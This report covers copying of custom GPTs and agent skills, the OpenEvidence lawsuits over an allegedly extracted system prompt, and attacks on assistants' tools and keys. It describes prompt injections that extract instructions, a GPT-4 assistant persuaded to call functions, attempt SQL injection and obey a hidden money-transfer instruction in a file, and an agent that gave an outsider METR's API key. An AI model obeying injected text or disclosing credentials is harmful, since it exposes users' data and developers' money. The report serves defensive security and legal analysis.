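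Wei and colleagues were better placed to look for stolen instructions in the GPT Store, since they had extracted nearly 10,000 sets. They grouped the instructions by topic and compared those within each group, excluding pairs by the same developer. In 119 pairs the similarity in meaning was above 0.95, but many GPTs have instructions only a few words long, which can match by chance. When the researchers required scores above 0.95 for meaning, vocabulary and word order, 12 pairs remained, which they describe as identical. Ten of these pairs were no longer accessible in the store by the time they wrote. The paper's summary counts only the other two pairs, all writing aids, which were still online.

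Verbatim copying by other builders was probably uncommon, but less rare than the 12 pairs found among 10,000 GPTs suggest, because researchers can detect a copy only if their sample also contains the original. Wei and colleagues sampled about one in ten GPTs from a list of 100,000, so the chance of including both members of a given pair was about one in a hundred. Twelve pairs in the sample therefore suggest about 1,200 on the list. The estimate is rough because the researchers sampled separately from GPTs with heavy, moderate and light use.

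Zhang and colleagues found over 705 GPTs with nearly identical names and descriptions, and linked the duplication to how easily people could obtain instructions. Their figure has the same weakness as the larger count, since names and descriptions are public. The strongest candidates for deliberate imitation are 227 applications that Xie and colleagues found very similar to others in name, description and instructions together. Even for these, the comparison does not establish which application came first, because the researchers did not use publication dates.

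### Developers' complaints around the store's launch

When OpenAI opened the GPT Store on 10 January 2024, developers were already complaining of copies. In *A site is stealing and duplicating our GPTs*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described searching Google for their own GPT and finding one with the same image and description, whose author was listed as a web address, 9.tapgpts.com. Another developer reported that the same operator had copied a GPT's exact name, logo, description and starter questions.

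Others in the thread were sceptical. One thought the site was only a directory of links to the original GPTs, checked about 20 of them and found no copies. Another disputed the second developer's trademark claim, but had seen the evidence of copying and agreed that the operator had taken everything "wholesale and verbatim".

On the day of the launch, Virtualization & Cloud Review published *Research Assistants Lead New 'GPT Store' Offerings, but Theft Mars Debut*, in which Becky Nagel, an executive at the site's parent company, said that someone had copied the name, icon and workings of her GPT Copy Editor. She believed the same people had copied thousands of GPTs, perhaps hoping that one would become popular and earn a share of the store's revenue. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* had just announced a revenue programme for the first quarter of 2024, which would start by paying builders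 in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs.

Nagel did not know how the copyists had done it. Apart from her remark about how the GPT worked, these complaints concern names, images, descriptions and starter questions, which any visitor can see. The copyists may also have extracted instructions, but they could have produced everything the developers saw without them.

Complaints to OpenAI had mixed results. The developer whose logo was copied used the "Report" function and filled in a copyright takedown form, and said OpenAI removed the copy within days. In the *My GPT is copycated* thread, a developer of ChatGPT plugins (an earlier product) said OpenAI took a few weeks to refuse a similar complaint about plugins with the same names. Both developers had trademark applications pending, but the one whose complaint succeeded could also claim copyright in a logo. The owner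 of GPTsHunter, an unofficial directory, wrote in the same thread that he had received complaints about the tapgpts account and was about to block all its GPTs.

By late 2026, OpenAI's phase-out of custom GPTs had largely stopped new copies from entering the store, but existing copies can stay until their retirement date unless OpenAI removes them sooner.

### Copied skills in 2026

Copying has continued among skills, the readable instruction packages that are replacing custom GPTs. Zhu, Guo and colleagues compared 137,470 public skills in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) and found that 66.8% belonged to at least one clone pair. In 95.3% of the pairs, different authors had published the two skills.

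Their method compares a skill's metadata (such as its name and description), prose and code separately, because a copyist may change one but not the others. In one of their examples, an author copied a skill for testing websites for a security flaw and moved all 26 code blocks into separate files. The similarity between the two versions was still about 0.95 for metadata and 0.60 for prose, but it was zero for code because the copy's main file no longer contained any. A simple average of the three scores would be 0.52, which looks like a weak match.

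Zhu and colleagues avoid this by treating missing code as no evidence either way. They also multiply the scores in pairs, here 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 for metadata and prose, so that agreement in two parts can count for more than the two scores would separately. A statistical model trained on labelled pairs of skills turns the six numbers into a probability that one skill is a clone of the other. The full system combines this with a comparison of the whole text.

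The system found 139 of the 150 clones in a test set of 300 pairs. Its reported precision of 0.952 implies about seven false alarms among the other 150 pairs. Clones are much rarer among all possible pairs of 137,470 skills, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the matches there.

The total of 1.06 million clone pairs also makes cloning look more extensive than it is, because 100 copies of one skill form 4,950 pairs. A more useful figure is the 56,043 distinct skills that remain after merging the clones, or one for every 2.45 listings. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) likewise found that cloning is pervasive among skills and MCP servers, and warns that raw counts of tools are a poor guide to their variety.

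The two-thirds figure is not a rate of theft, because people share skills through public repositories, where copying and adapting is normal. The author who moved the code into separate files had left the original author's name in place. Zhu and colleagues describe their clone types as evidence of similar structure, not of where a skill came from. In the custom GPT studies, by contrast, the GPTs' instructions were hidden, so copying them was more suspicious but also harder to detect.

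### Lost revenue, confused users and damaged reputations

A clone can cost a developer money only if the original would have earned some. Nagel said her GPT was never going to make money. Most GPTs also have few users to lose. Zhang and colleagues found that the top 1% accounted for 90% of daily use.

A clone may also save the developer money. Suppose the travel assistant's developer earns a $4 commission on each booking, one in 50 users makes a booking, and each user makes three searches, which cost the developer $0.02 each. If a clone draws away 1,000 users, the developer loses $80 in commissions but saves $60 in search fees.

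Some developers described losing users to copies. In *OpenAI Bans in favor of cheaters?*, a developer complained that a rival copied each change to his research GPT, including a new feature for producing downloadable files. He said OpenAI then banned the original while the copy stayed in the store's ranking. The rival could have imitated the new feature just by using the GPT, so keeping the instructions secret would not have prevented the imitation.

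Copies outside ChatGPT could also take paying customers. In a later post in *A site is stealing and duplicating our GPTs*, a developer reported that a site called YesChat.ai had copied a GPT about nuclear safety and seemed to sell access for less than a ChatGPT Plus subscription. In *What are the latest strategies for prevening prompt leaks?*, another developer accused the same site of cloning Fintech Buddy, a GPT that helps people choose a bank account. That developer had selected the banks and condensed their brochures. Neither developer gave a figure for lost income.

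Skills have clearer prices. *SkillCODER* (2026), a paper on tracing unauthorised copies, puts the price of individual agent capabilities at $50 to over $5,000 a month. Actual earnings may be much lower. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one marketplace, Claw Mart, advertised over 2,000 listings and over $100,000 in total earnings for their creators, which works out to roughly $50 per listing.

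The evidence that copies confuse users is also indirect. Xie and colleagues report that 674 of the 3,509 squatting applications had more than 1,000 conversations each, and that one had nearly 13 million. Of the 9,575 clones, 1,747 had more than 1,000 conversations and the most popular had 27.5 million, but most had few users, with a typical count of around ten conversations. Text matching counts every application in a group as a clone, including the original, so the most popular one may be the application that others copied.

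Conversation counts also cannot show whether users thought they were talking to a different developer's application, but a few users have reported this kind of confusion. In *These GPTs are downright deceptive*, one user described being almost fooled by a GPT presented as Suno AI, a music generator, until it sent them to the same website as another GPT, which was presented as coming from ChatGPT. The first GPT falsely used a company's name, which did not require copying anyone's instructions.

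A bad copy may also harm the original developer's reputation if users blame the developer for what it does. Xie and colleagues inspected samples by hand and found that 65 of 347 squatting applications (18.7%) and 18 of 370 clones (4.9%) broke the stores' policies. The paper's abstract says that the malicious behaviour included phishing, malware distribution and aggressive advertising, but the detailed results are much milder and list no malware. About 57 of the 65 squatters steered users towards sexual, violent or illegal content, seven encouraged users to break the rules, and one linked to an unknown website. Of the 18 clones, 13 promoted inappropriate content, three made fraudulent promises such as a "high win rate", and two encouraged rule-breaking.

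Xie and colleagues also did not inspect a sample of ordinary applications, so the 4.9% may be no higher than the overall rate in the stores. They did not ask whether users had blamed the original developers either.

Copying a skill can also copy its flaws. Zhu and colleagues started with 938 skills that contained security-relevant code patterns and followed their clone links to 6,376 related skills. Of these, 2,676 contained the same pattern as the skill that led to them. Such a pattern does not prove that a skill is dangerous, but where it is a real flaw, the original author can fix only the original, because skills usually carry no record of what they were copied from and the registries do not track it.

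## OpenEvidence's lawsuit over an extracted system prompt

OpenEvidence, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. On 26 February 2025 it sued a Montreal competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, accusing them of using prompt injection to steal its system prompt. The docket tracker PacerMonitor (2025) lists the suit in the federal district court for Massachusetts as case 1:25-cv-10471, before Judge Myong J. Joun. The suit ended eight months after it was filed, without a decision on the merits, and nobody has established that Pathway obtained the prompt.

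### Allegations and denials

According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), members of the public could ask the chatbot two questions a week. Healthcare professionals got a more powerful model and unlimited questions if they registered with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that a US government agency assigns to them. Mullie allegedly registered on 27 September 2024 with the NPI of a real professional in Florida. On 9 November he allegedly sent dozens of prompt injections, asking openly for the system prompt in some and hiding the request in a question about a drug in others.

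The complaint describes these attempts in detail but is vague about their results. OpenEvidence concedes that the full scope of what Pathway obtained "remains unclear". It alleges that Pathway got some or all of the prompt and used it to improve a competing product, but only "on information and belief", meaning that it suspects this without direct knowledge. OpenEvidence also calls the attacks "sophisticated", though it notes that articles about prompt injection routinely quote one of the phrases Mullie typed.

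Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 16 June, describes the affair as just one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Mullie is a licensed doctor in Canada and has no NPI. Pathway calls the one he gave "inaccurate" but does not address whether it belonged to someone in Florida. It says he registered under his real name and email address, and that OpenEvidence's own technical lead had opened a Pathway account while posing as a doctor, but no court tested either company's version of events.

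### What each claim required

OpenEvidence brought five claims.

| Claim | What OpenEvidence had to prove | Pathway's main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret misappropriation, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act | It had a trade secret connected with interstate or foreign commerce, and Pathway misappropriated it | OpenEvidence described no specific secret and alleged only attempts |
| Unauthorised access, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Pathway intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and thereby obtained information | The website was public, and Pathway obtained nothing |
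| Breach of the terms of use | The parties had a valid contract, OpenEvidence was ready to perform its side, and Pathway's breach caused harm | The terms were not a contract, and no harm followed |
| Circumvention, under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | A technological measure controlled access to a copyrighted work, and Pathway circumvented it | Mullie used an ordinary account and typed questions |
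| Unfair competition, under Massachusetts law | Pathway harmed it by unfair or deceptive conduct, primarily and substantially in Massachusetts | Pathway acted in Canada and took nothing |

The lack of any proven disclosure weakened most of these claims. In a civil case, misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret, so a failed attempt does not qualify. OpenEvidence pleaded "actual or threatened" misappropriation, presumably because the Act lets a court issue an injunction against threatened misappropriation. An injunction might have stopped further attempts, but OpenEvidence could hardly have won damages for the loss of a secret it still had.

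On computer access, Pathway relied on *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court reasoned that the public parts of a website have no access limits to violate. The decision was not binding in Massachusetts, which is in a different circuit. Pathway also argued that Mullie could have typed the same questions without an account. But people without an account were limited to two questions a week, so even 24 questions would have taken 12 weeks, and they would have gone to a different model. The registration form did restrict access, even if a false number was enough to get past it.

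A civil suit under the CFAA usually requires a loss of at least $5,000, and OpenEvidence said it had spent well over that investigating and blocking Pathway's accounts. Pathway replied that this spending did not count because its questions had damaged nothing. The statute's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, which favours OpenEvidence if Pathway committed one.

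The contract claim was probably the easiest to prove, at least on the question of breach. The terms banned impersonation, inaccurate registration details and attempts to get around protective measures, so a user could break them without extracting anything. Pathway called the terms "browsewrap", meaning terms that claim to bind anyone who uses the site, and argued that Massachusetts courts do not enforce them. But its argument dealt with visitors who had not registered, and Mullie had registered. Harm would have been harder to show, since a failed extraction causes little loss beyond the cost of investigating it.

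Section 1201 is aimed at people who break digital locks such as encryption and passwords. Pathway Medical cited a 2024 report in which the US Copyright Office found that the section does not prevent research that uses adversarial prompts. On Pathway's reading, the Office's reason was that such prompts are technologically no different from ordinary ones. But the Office was considering researchers, not a competitor with a false NPI. The section also covers anyone who "avoids" or "bypasses" a protective measure, and OpenEvidence could argue that this includes tricking a model trained to refuse. A court would first have to accept that a model's tendency to refuse is an access control.

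### Whether a prompt is secret if the model can recite it

To count as a trade secret, information must have value because others do not know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. OpenEvidence had its employees sign confidentiality agreements, let only a handful of them see the prompt, and trained the model to resist prompt injection.

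OpenEvidence's best argument is that the law requires only reasonable measures to protect a trade secret. The trade secret lawyers Gershenson and Pope (2026) note in *Trade Secrets 2026* that early litigants have drawn a parallel with conventional software, where a company can sell a program as compiled machine code and still protect its source code.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because recovering source code from machine code is hard, while a chatbot can disclose its prompt in plain English. Within weeks of the filing, Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) raised the objection that information a model gives away easily may never have been secret. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, likewise asked whether details that a model "freely provides" can still qualify. By then, researchers had published extraction rates above 90% for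 custom GPTs, so a developer would have difficulty claiming that a leak was unexpected.

If the chatbot refused every request, as Pathway says, then OpenEvidence's precautions had worked, but Pathway had misappropriated nothing. If the chatbot disclosed the prompt within 15 minutes, OpenEvidence could prove acquisition but would find it harder to prove secrecy. It could still have argued that a prompt is secret if a rival needs a false identity and dozens of disguised requests to get it. The developer of the travel assistant would find that argument harder to make, because anyone could open the application and the prompt's only protection might be a line asking the model to keep it confidential.

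OpenEvidence also had to identify the secret. Pathway complained that OpenEvidence had called the prompt a "blueprint" and a "crown jewel" without disclosing its contents to the court, even under seal. It also pointed out that Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts. A court might therefore expect the travel assistant's developer to identify something specific, such as an unusual method for ranking routes, and explain why competitors did not already know it.

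### Improper means or reverse engineering

The Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying the product itself, so a competitor may buy a rival's machine and take it apart. Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law* warns that reverse engineering through questioning is becoming more realistic as models sustain longer chains of reasoning.

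The argument for Pathway is that chatbots exist to answer questions, so questioning one is ordinary use. The developer chooses what to put in the model's context and can leave out anything too valuable to disclose. On this view, a competitor does nothing wrong by asking a chatbot for its system prompt.

OpenEvidence accepts that companies may test each other's chatbots. It compares this to a soda maker tasting a rival's drink, and prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises for the recipe. The argument is stronger when it rests on deception, because a user who disguises a request for the prompt as a medical question evidently expects an honest request to fail, and is trying to get past a refusal that the developer put there on purpose.

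A false statement to a model may not legally count as misrepresentation, because the model is not a person who relies on the statement. The false NPI is much closer to ordinary misrepresentation, since OpenEvidence used the number to decide who got full access. A judge could have ruled against Pathway on that ground without deciding whether prompt injection is itself improper.

The harder question would be unavoidable for most custom GPTs, because a copyist can open the travel assistant under their own name and ask for its instructions without lying to anyone. The copyist accepted OpenAI's terms rather than the developer's, so the developer may have no contract to enforce. The computer also belongs to OpenAI, so the developer would have to show a loss of its own to bring a CFAA claim.

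The developer must also connect the extraction to whoever published the clone. In February 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI, with leave to amend, because xAI had pointed to the conduct of eight former employees but to no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The case did not involve prompts, but a developer who finds a clone and cannot tell who extracted the text would have a similar problem.

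### Copyright, and clones that copy no text

In its circumvention claim, OpenEvidence named the chatbot's answers, source code and other software as copyrighted works, but it did not sue for copyright infringement. It is doubtful that the answers qualify, since US copyright protects only what a human has written.

Copyright would probably cover the travel assistant's 900 words of instructions if the developer wrote them personally. It protects original wording, even if it has no literary merit, but not single phrases or stock openings. Someone who pasted the whole text into a new GPT would be copying protected expression. The developer would normally have to register the work before suing in the United States, but would not have to show that it was secret. How easily the model could be made to recite the text would therefore matter much less than in a trade secret case.

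Copyright does not cover ideas, procedures or methods of operation, so anyone may write different instructions that also warn travellers about connections under 55 minutes. Anyone may also use the facts in the 40 pages of notes, such as an airline's baggage allowance, although the developer may have rights in the wording and in an original selection or arrangement of the facts.

This makes imitation hard to stop. A copyist who reconstructs an application's instructions through conversation, as Wei and colleagues did, may take nearly everything useful in it without copying its protected wording. Trade secret law also offers little help if the copyist only observed the application's behavior, because that looks like reverse engineering. A contract might forbid it, but only for people who have agreed to the terms. OpenEvidence complained that Pathway had copied its features and interface, but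 none of its five claims treated that imitation as unlawful in itself.

### Settlements instead of a ruling

In August 2025 Doximity, another OpenEvidence competitor, announced that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit on 23 October without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in a suit it had filed against Doximity in the same court on 20 June. In that suit, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, OpenEvidence accused Doximity's engineers of posing as doctors to extract its code.

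OpenEvidence later dropped its trade secret claims against Doximity. In early 2026 Judge Richard G. Stearns let it proceed with claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*. He also let Doximity proceed with counterclaims that included false advertising and defamation. He did not find that Doximity had hacked anything, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim. The ruling suggests that computer access and contract claims are workable for a developer whose application restricts who may register, but it gives much weaker support to a developer whose application is open to all.

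A better-known 2026 ruling, in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, offers limited help with the OpenEvidence case. Perplexity's browser assistant shopped in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request. A district court granted Amazon an injunction on 9 March, and Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the appeal judges assessed only who was likely to win. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) concludes that the CFAA is less of a concern where the user's own device contacts the outside website, but calls the holding narrow. The dispute was about whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers at all. Mullie typed into OpenEvidence's chatbot himself, so the question in his case was whether he had permission.

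On 15 October 2026, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported the settlement five days later. OpenEvidence had already settled a similar California suit against Veracity Health in October 2025. None of the three suits produced a ruling on whether a prompt remains a trade secret when a model can be made to output it, or on whether prompt injection is improper when the attacker uses a genuine account. Because Pathway joined the 2026 settlement, OpenEvidence is unlikely to put those questions to a court again in this dispute.

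## Using an assistant to call its developer's API or reveal its key

The dispute between OpenEvidence and its competitors was over text. If an application also has an API connection, an outsider can misuse the connected service through the model or steal its API key.

### The Assistants API test of 2023

In late 2023 OpenAI released the Assistants API, which let developers build assistants into their own products. To test it, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues built a GPT-4 assistant for a fictional food-delivery company (*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, 2023). The assistant could take orders and answer support questions through functions such as get_menu(), order_dish() and refund_eligible(). These functions serve the same purpose as Actions in a custom GPT, except that the developer's own program carries out the calls.

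The researchers posed as a malicious customer and asked the assistant for the function schemas, which it readily gave in full. They then told it which functions to call and what values to pass. It always complied, without checking that the values were of the types the schema requires, such as a number rather than a word. They also got the assistant to suggest an SQL injection attack on one of its developer's functions and then attempt it. In SQL injection, an attacker writes input that a database will run as part of a command instead of treating as data.

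Disclosing the schema made the later steps easier. Pelrine and colleagues note that a schema is not usually sensitive by itself, but an ordinary customer of the delivery company would not know that a function for checking refunds existed or what input it took. Someone who has read the schema can ask for that function by name and supply the right input.

The assistant sometimes refused calls that looked harmful, such as a transfer of money to a new account, but the researchers easily persuaded it to make them. They also gave an assistant a file containing a hidden instruction to call a money-transfer function, and the assistant made the call when a user asked it only to summarise the file.

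The researchers built these assistants themselves as case studies, and the paper gives no success rates. Because the delivery company was fictional, the test shows which calls GPT-4 would request, but not which ones a real service would have accepted. A few months later, published GPTs disclosed less. Fewer than half of those with external APIs revealed their tool details to Zhang and colleagues.

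GPT-4 is also long out of date. Pelrine and colleagues expected many of their attacks to work on later models, since none depended on details of GPT-4, but they did not test this. Newer models may well refuse more of these requests, but an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, so a developer who relies on refusals needs the model to refuse every time. Short of that, the paper's advice to treat any function the model can call as cautiously as a public API is still sound.

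Estimates of how many custom GPTs have such functions vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found external APIs in 202 GPTs, or 2.6% of their sample, while Wu and colleagues found them in 4.6% of a larger crawl. Wei and colleagues found 1,568 tool schemas among 10,000 GPTs, which would be a share of 15.7% if each schema came from a different GPT. The three groups chose their samples and detected tools in different ways, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean that connections became more common. All three figures also overstate the number of developers with much to lose, because an Action that fetches free public data, such as a weather forecast, gives an attacker little to misuse.

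### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the underlying problem the confused deputy. A deputy is a program that has legitimate rights, and it is confused when someone without those rights gets it to use them on their behalf. In the standard example, a compiler, a program that translates code, has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission runs the compiler and names the billing file as the place to save output. The compiler overwrites the file because the operating system checks only the compiler's permission.

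Every check in this example worked as intended, and nobody broke in or stole a password. The same is true when a customer gets the food-delivery assistant to call a function that the customer could not call directly. The company's server accepts the request because it is well formed and comes from the company's own assistant.

Language models are especially unsuited to deciding what each user is allowed to do. An ordinary program can record which user made a request and check that record before acting. A model reads everything in one context, so it can mistake a sentence from a file for an instruction from the developer, and it can't tell from the text alone whether a claim such as "I'm the account holder" is true. The service that carries out the call therefore has to check the user's permissions, and the model's judgement can only be an extra precaution.

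### Two ways to misuse the travel assistant

A script could open the travel assistant and repeatedly ask it for fares. At $0.02 per call, 5,000 searches would cost the developer $100. One chat running 100 searches an hour would take 50 hours to make that many, but ten such chats at once would take five.

A loss of a hundred dollars matters because the assistant has a thin margin. On the figures used earlier, the average user brings in $0.08 in commission and costs $0.06 in searches, leaving a profit of $0.02. The developer therefore needs 5,000 ordinary users to make up for one afternoon of scripted searches. The person running the script might be a rival or might want a free table of fares.

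Suppose the developer adds a second tool, which looks up existing bookings. It takes a customer number and returns the customer's name, flights and telephone number. The developer connects it with a single API key that can open every customer's record. When a traveller types "I'm customer 48213, when do I leave?", the model copies the number into the call. The booking service then checks the key and returns the record.

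If the traveller types 48214 instead, the service returns somebody else's record. This takes no prompt injection, because the developer built the tool to pass on the number. The developer could put the right customer number in the instructions and tell the model to use no other, but the protection would again depend on the model refusing every time. A script that made 5,000 lookups could collect the details of up to 5,000 people.

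The remedy is per-user authorisation at the API. With OAuth, each call carries the signed-in traveller's token, which the booking service uses to identify the customer and return only their bookings, whatever customer number the model has written. An attacker can still get the model to request bookings for customer 48214, but nothing the attacker types can change the token, because OpenAI's server adds it outside the model's context. The developer could then remove the customer number from the schema, since the service no longer needs it.

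Per-user authorisation does not stop the fare searches, which are a problem only because there are so many of them. Anyone with an account may search for fares, including the person with the script, so the service would check the token 5,000 times and correctly approve every call.

That calls for a rate limit. If the fare service allowed each user 30 searches a day, one account could cost the developer at most $0.60 a day and would need 167 days to reach 5,000 searches. A traveller with flexible dates, whose question triggers seven searches, could still ask four such questions a day. The same limit would protect the booking lookup poorly, because leaking 30 strangers' records a day is still serious.

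A per-user limit works only if the fare service can tell users apart. If all calls arrive with the developer's one key and nothing to identify the user, the service can only cap the total. A cap of 2,000 searches a day would limit the daily loss to $40, but an attacker who used them all early in the day would shut out every other traveller until the next day. Requiring users to sign in therefore also helps against overuse, but only in combination with a limit, and an attacker can register more than one account.

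The hidden instruction in Pelrine and colleagues' file exposes a different weakness in per-user authorisation, because the victim is the user, who is entitled to transfer money from the account. If the user had signed in to a bank with OAuth, the bank would have received a valid token from the right customer and found nothing wrong. A confirmation prompt that shows the amount and the recipient before the transfer might stop the attack if the user reads it.

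### Several tools in one context

The risk from a hidden instruction grows with the number of tools, because the results of every tool go into the same context the model uses to write its next call. Suppose the travel assistant can search the web, look up the user's booking and send email, and a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to email the reader's booking to a certain address. The page's author cannot use the tools directly, but when the user asks about the hotel, the model reads the page and may then look up the booking and email it.

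The booking lookup and the email tool might each pass a security review separately, since the lookup returns only the signed-in user's own data and the email tool has no access to bookings. The leak becomes possible when one model can read the lookup's output and write the email tool's input. The booking service's operator cannot prevent this alone because it doesn't know which other tools the developer has connected.

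An assistant with n tools has n(n − 1) routes from one tool to another, because each tool's output can influence calls to the n − 1 others. Four tools have 12 routes and ten have 90. Most are harmless. An attacker needs a route, or a chain of them, from a tool that reads strangers' text, such as a web search, to one that can send something out or spend money. The chain may pass through a tool that reads private data.

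Pelrine and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 gave more weight to text from functions and files than to users' messages, which might have let an attacker get round its safeguards against harmful answers. That attack failed, but the money transfer had not required GPT-4 to give the file more weight than the user's messages, only to follow an instruction it found there.

### How an outsider got METR's key from an agent

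In March 2026 an outsider stole an API key by asking an AI agent for it. The key belonged to METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and managing them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately made the dashboard reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. But the dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written most of it from plain-language requests, and a fault in the code silently switched off the login check. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the dashboard.

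METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. Such lists are easy to get because public logs record the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. After finding the dashboard, the attacker prompted an agent to reveal the API key for its model provider. The attacker also added an SSH key, a login credential that would let them return to the server later.

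Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen API key to consume model credits worth an estimated $600,000. The provider had given METR the credits for free, so METR was not billed for them.

The agent could reveal the key because both were on the same server. METR does not describe how the agent read the key, but an agent that can run commands can usually open the files and settings on its machine, and whatever it opens enters its context. The same request would not have revealed the key in a custom GPT with the key stored in the proper place, because the key stays out of the model's context. Developers who switch from custom GPTs to running their own agents can easily lose that separation between the key and the model's context.

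A more cautious model might not have prevented the theft, because someone who can add a login credential to a server can probably also read a key stored there without an agent's help. The failed login check was the more serious fault. It failed open, meaning that it let everyone in when it broke. If it had locked everyone out instead, the researcher would have noticed at once.

The loss was larger because the key belonged to METR's general account for public models, which had no spending limit. METR sorts its data and credentials by sensitivity, and it ranks keys to public models as the least sensitive credentials because they do not give access to anything confidential. The researcher had no access to the more sensitive levels, and METR believes that the attacker obtained no sensitive information. But the ranking considers only confidentiality, and a thief can profit from a key that gives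 no access to confidential information.

METR gives three reasons why it took so long to notice. Its staff were used to experiments that use huge numbers of tokens and to frequent odd error messages about rate limits, many of which did not reflect high usage. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. The credits were also free, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out, and the provider offered no way to cap spending on that kind of key.

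The travel assistant's developer could notice the theft more easily, because the fare service's bill would be far above the usual $60 a day. But a monthly bill could arrive weeks after the theft. At the rate used earlier for a script with the key, $3,600 an hour, the developer would owe $86,400 after one day.

When METR realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, it shut down the server, replaced all the credentials on it, and told the AI company. It later tightened its rules on keeping METR credentials on personal machines, introduced a security review for applications that researchers put online, and added spending alerts to keys where it could.

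Attackers returned in May. METR had been tipped off that they wanted money and possibly access to the most advanced models, and it watched them use AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, a public METR website accepted database queries meant to reach only published data, but a bug let the queries reach unpublished data too. Like the travel assistant's booking lookup, the website had access to more than its users were entitled to see. An independent researcher reported the bug. The attackers had also probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained unpublished data.

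### The market for stolen AI credentials

Someone who steals a key like METR's can sell the access it gives. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers this trade among other criminal uses of AI. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, Google's analysts saw both more buyers and more sellers of AI accounts on underground markets during 2026, and the average advertised price per account more than doubled. The rise in prices despite more competition among sellers suggests that demand grew faster than supply, although the accounts may not have sold at the advertised prices.

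SecurityBrief reports that buyers mainly want accounts for Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Some programs that steal passwords from infected computers now also search the configuration files of coding assistants, where API keys may be stored in plain text. Google's analysts found more than 23,800 stolen secrets on one criminal server, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services.

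Google published a second report, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), on 2 November. LLMjacking means using someone else's paid access to a language model. In the cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, charges passed $100,000 in one day and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Organisations call in Mandiant for serious incidents, so these cases probably cost more than most.

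Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a trade in stolen access in which one group breaks in and another runs "LLM Mixers", services that pool the access and sell it to subscribers. One of them, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. Google concludes from the price that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

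One supplier's stolen keys were used to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or about $2 per call. Jet Night would need over 16,000 subscribers to take in that much in a month. A reseller can therefore cost a victim much more than it earns, and it has little reason to use a stolen key sparingly, because the owner may revoke the key at any time.

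Google distinguishes LLMjacking from cruder theft, in which people manipulate a company's support chatbot into doing unrelated work, such as writing code. LLMjackers bypass the chatbot and use the model behind it, either through an exposed connection or with a valid key. The travel assistant faces both LLMjacking and this cruder theft.

How fast a thief can use a stolen key depends on the service's limits. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026 that the security firm CrowdStrike investigated. An attacker with a stolen cloud credential sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began to restrict them. Many of the requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers.

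Rate limits are also less effective when an attacker can use a stolen credential to create more credentials. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one attacker in Google's November report who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts (accounts for programs) to get past the limits. Another tried to generate more API keys from inside the victim's cloud projects. A limit on each key would not have contained either attacker for long, but a limit on the whole account might have.

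The travel assistant's fare-search key would be harder to sell than a language model key, because almost any criminal can use a language model but few need thousands of air fares. A custom GPT contains no key for the model, because OpenAI runs the model and the developer supplies only the keys for outside services. Developers who build an assistant through a model provider's API hold a model key, and it may be worth more to a thief than everything else in the application.

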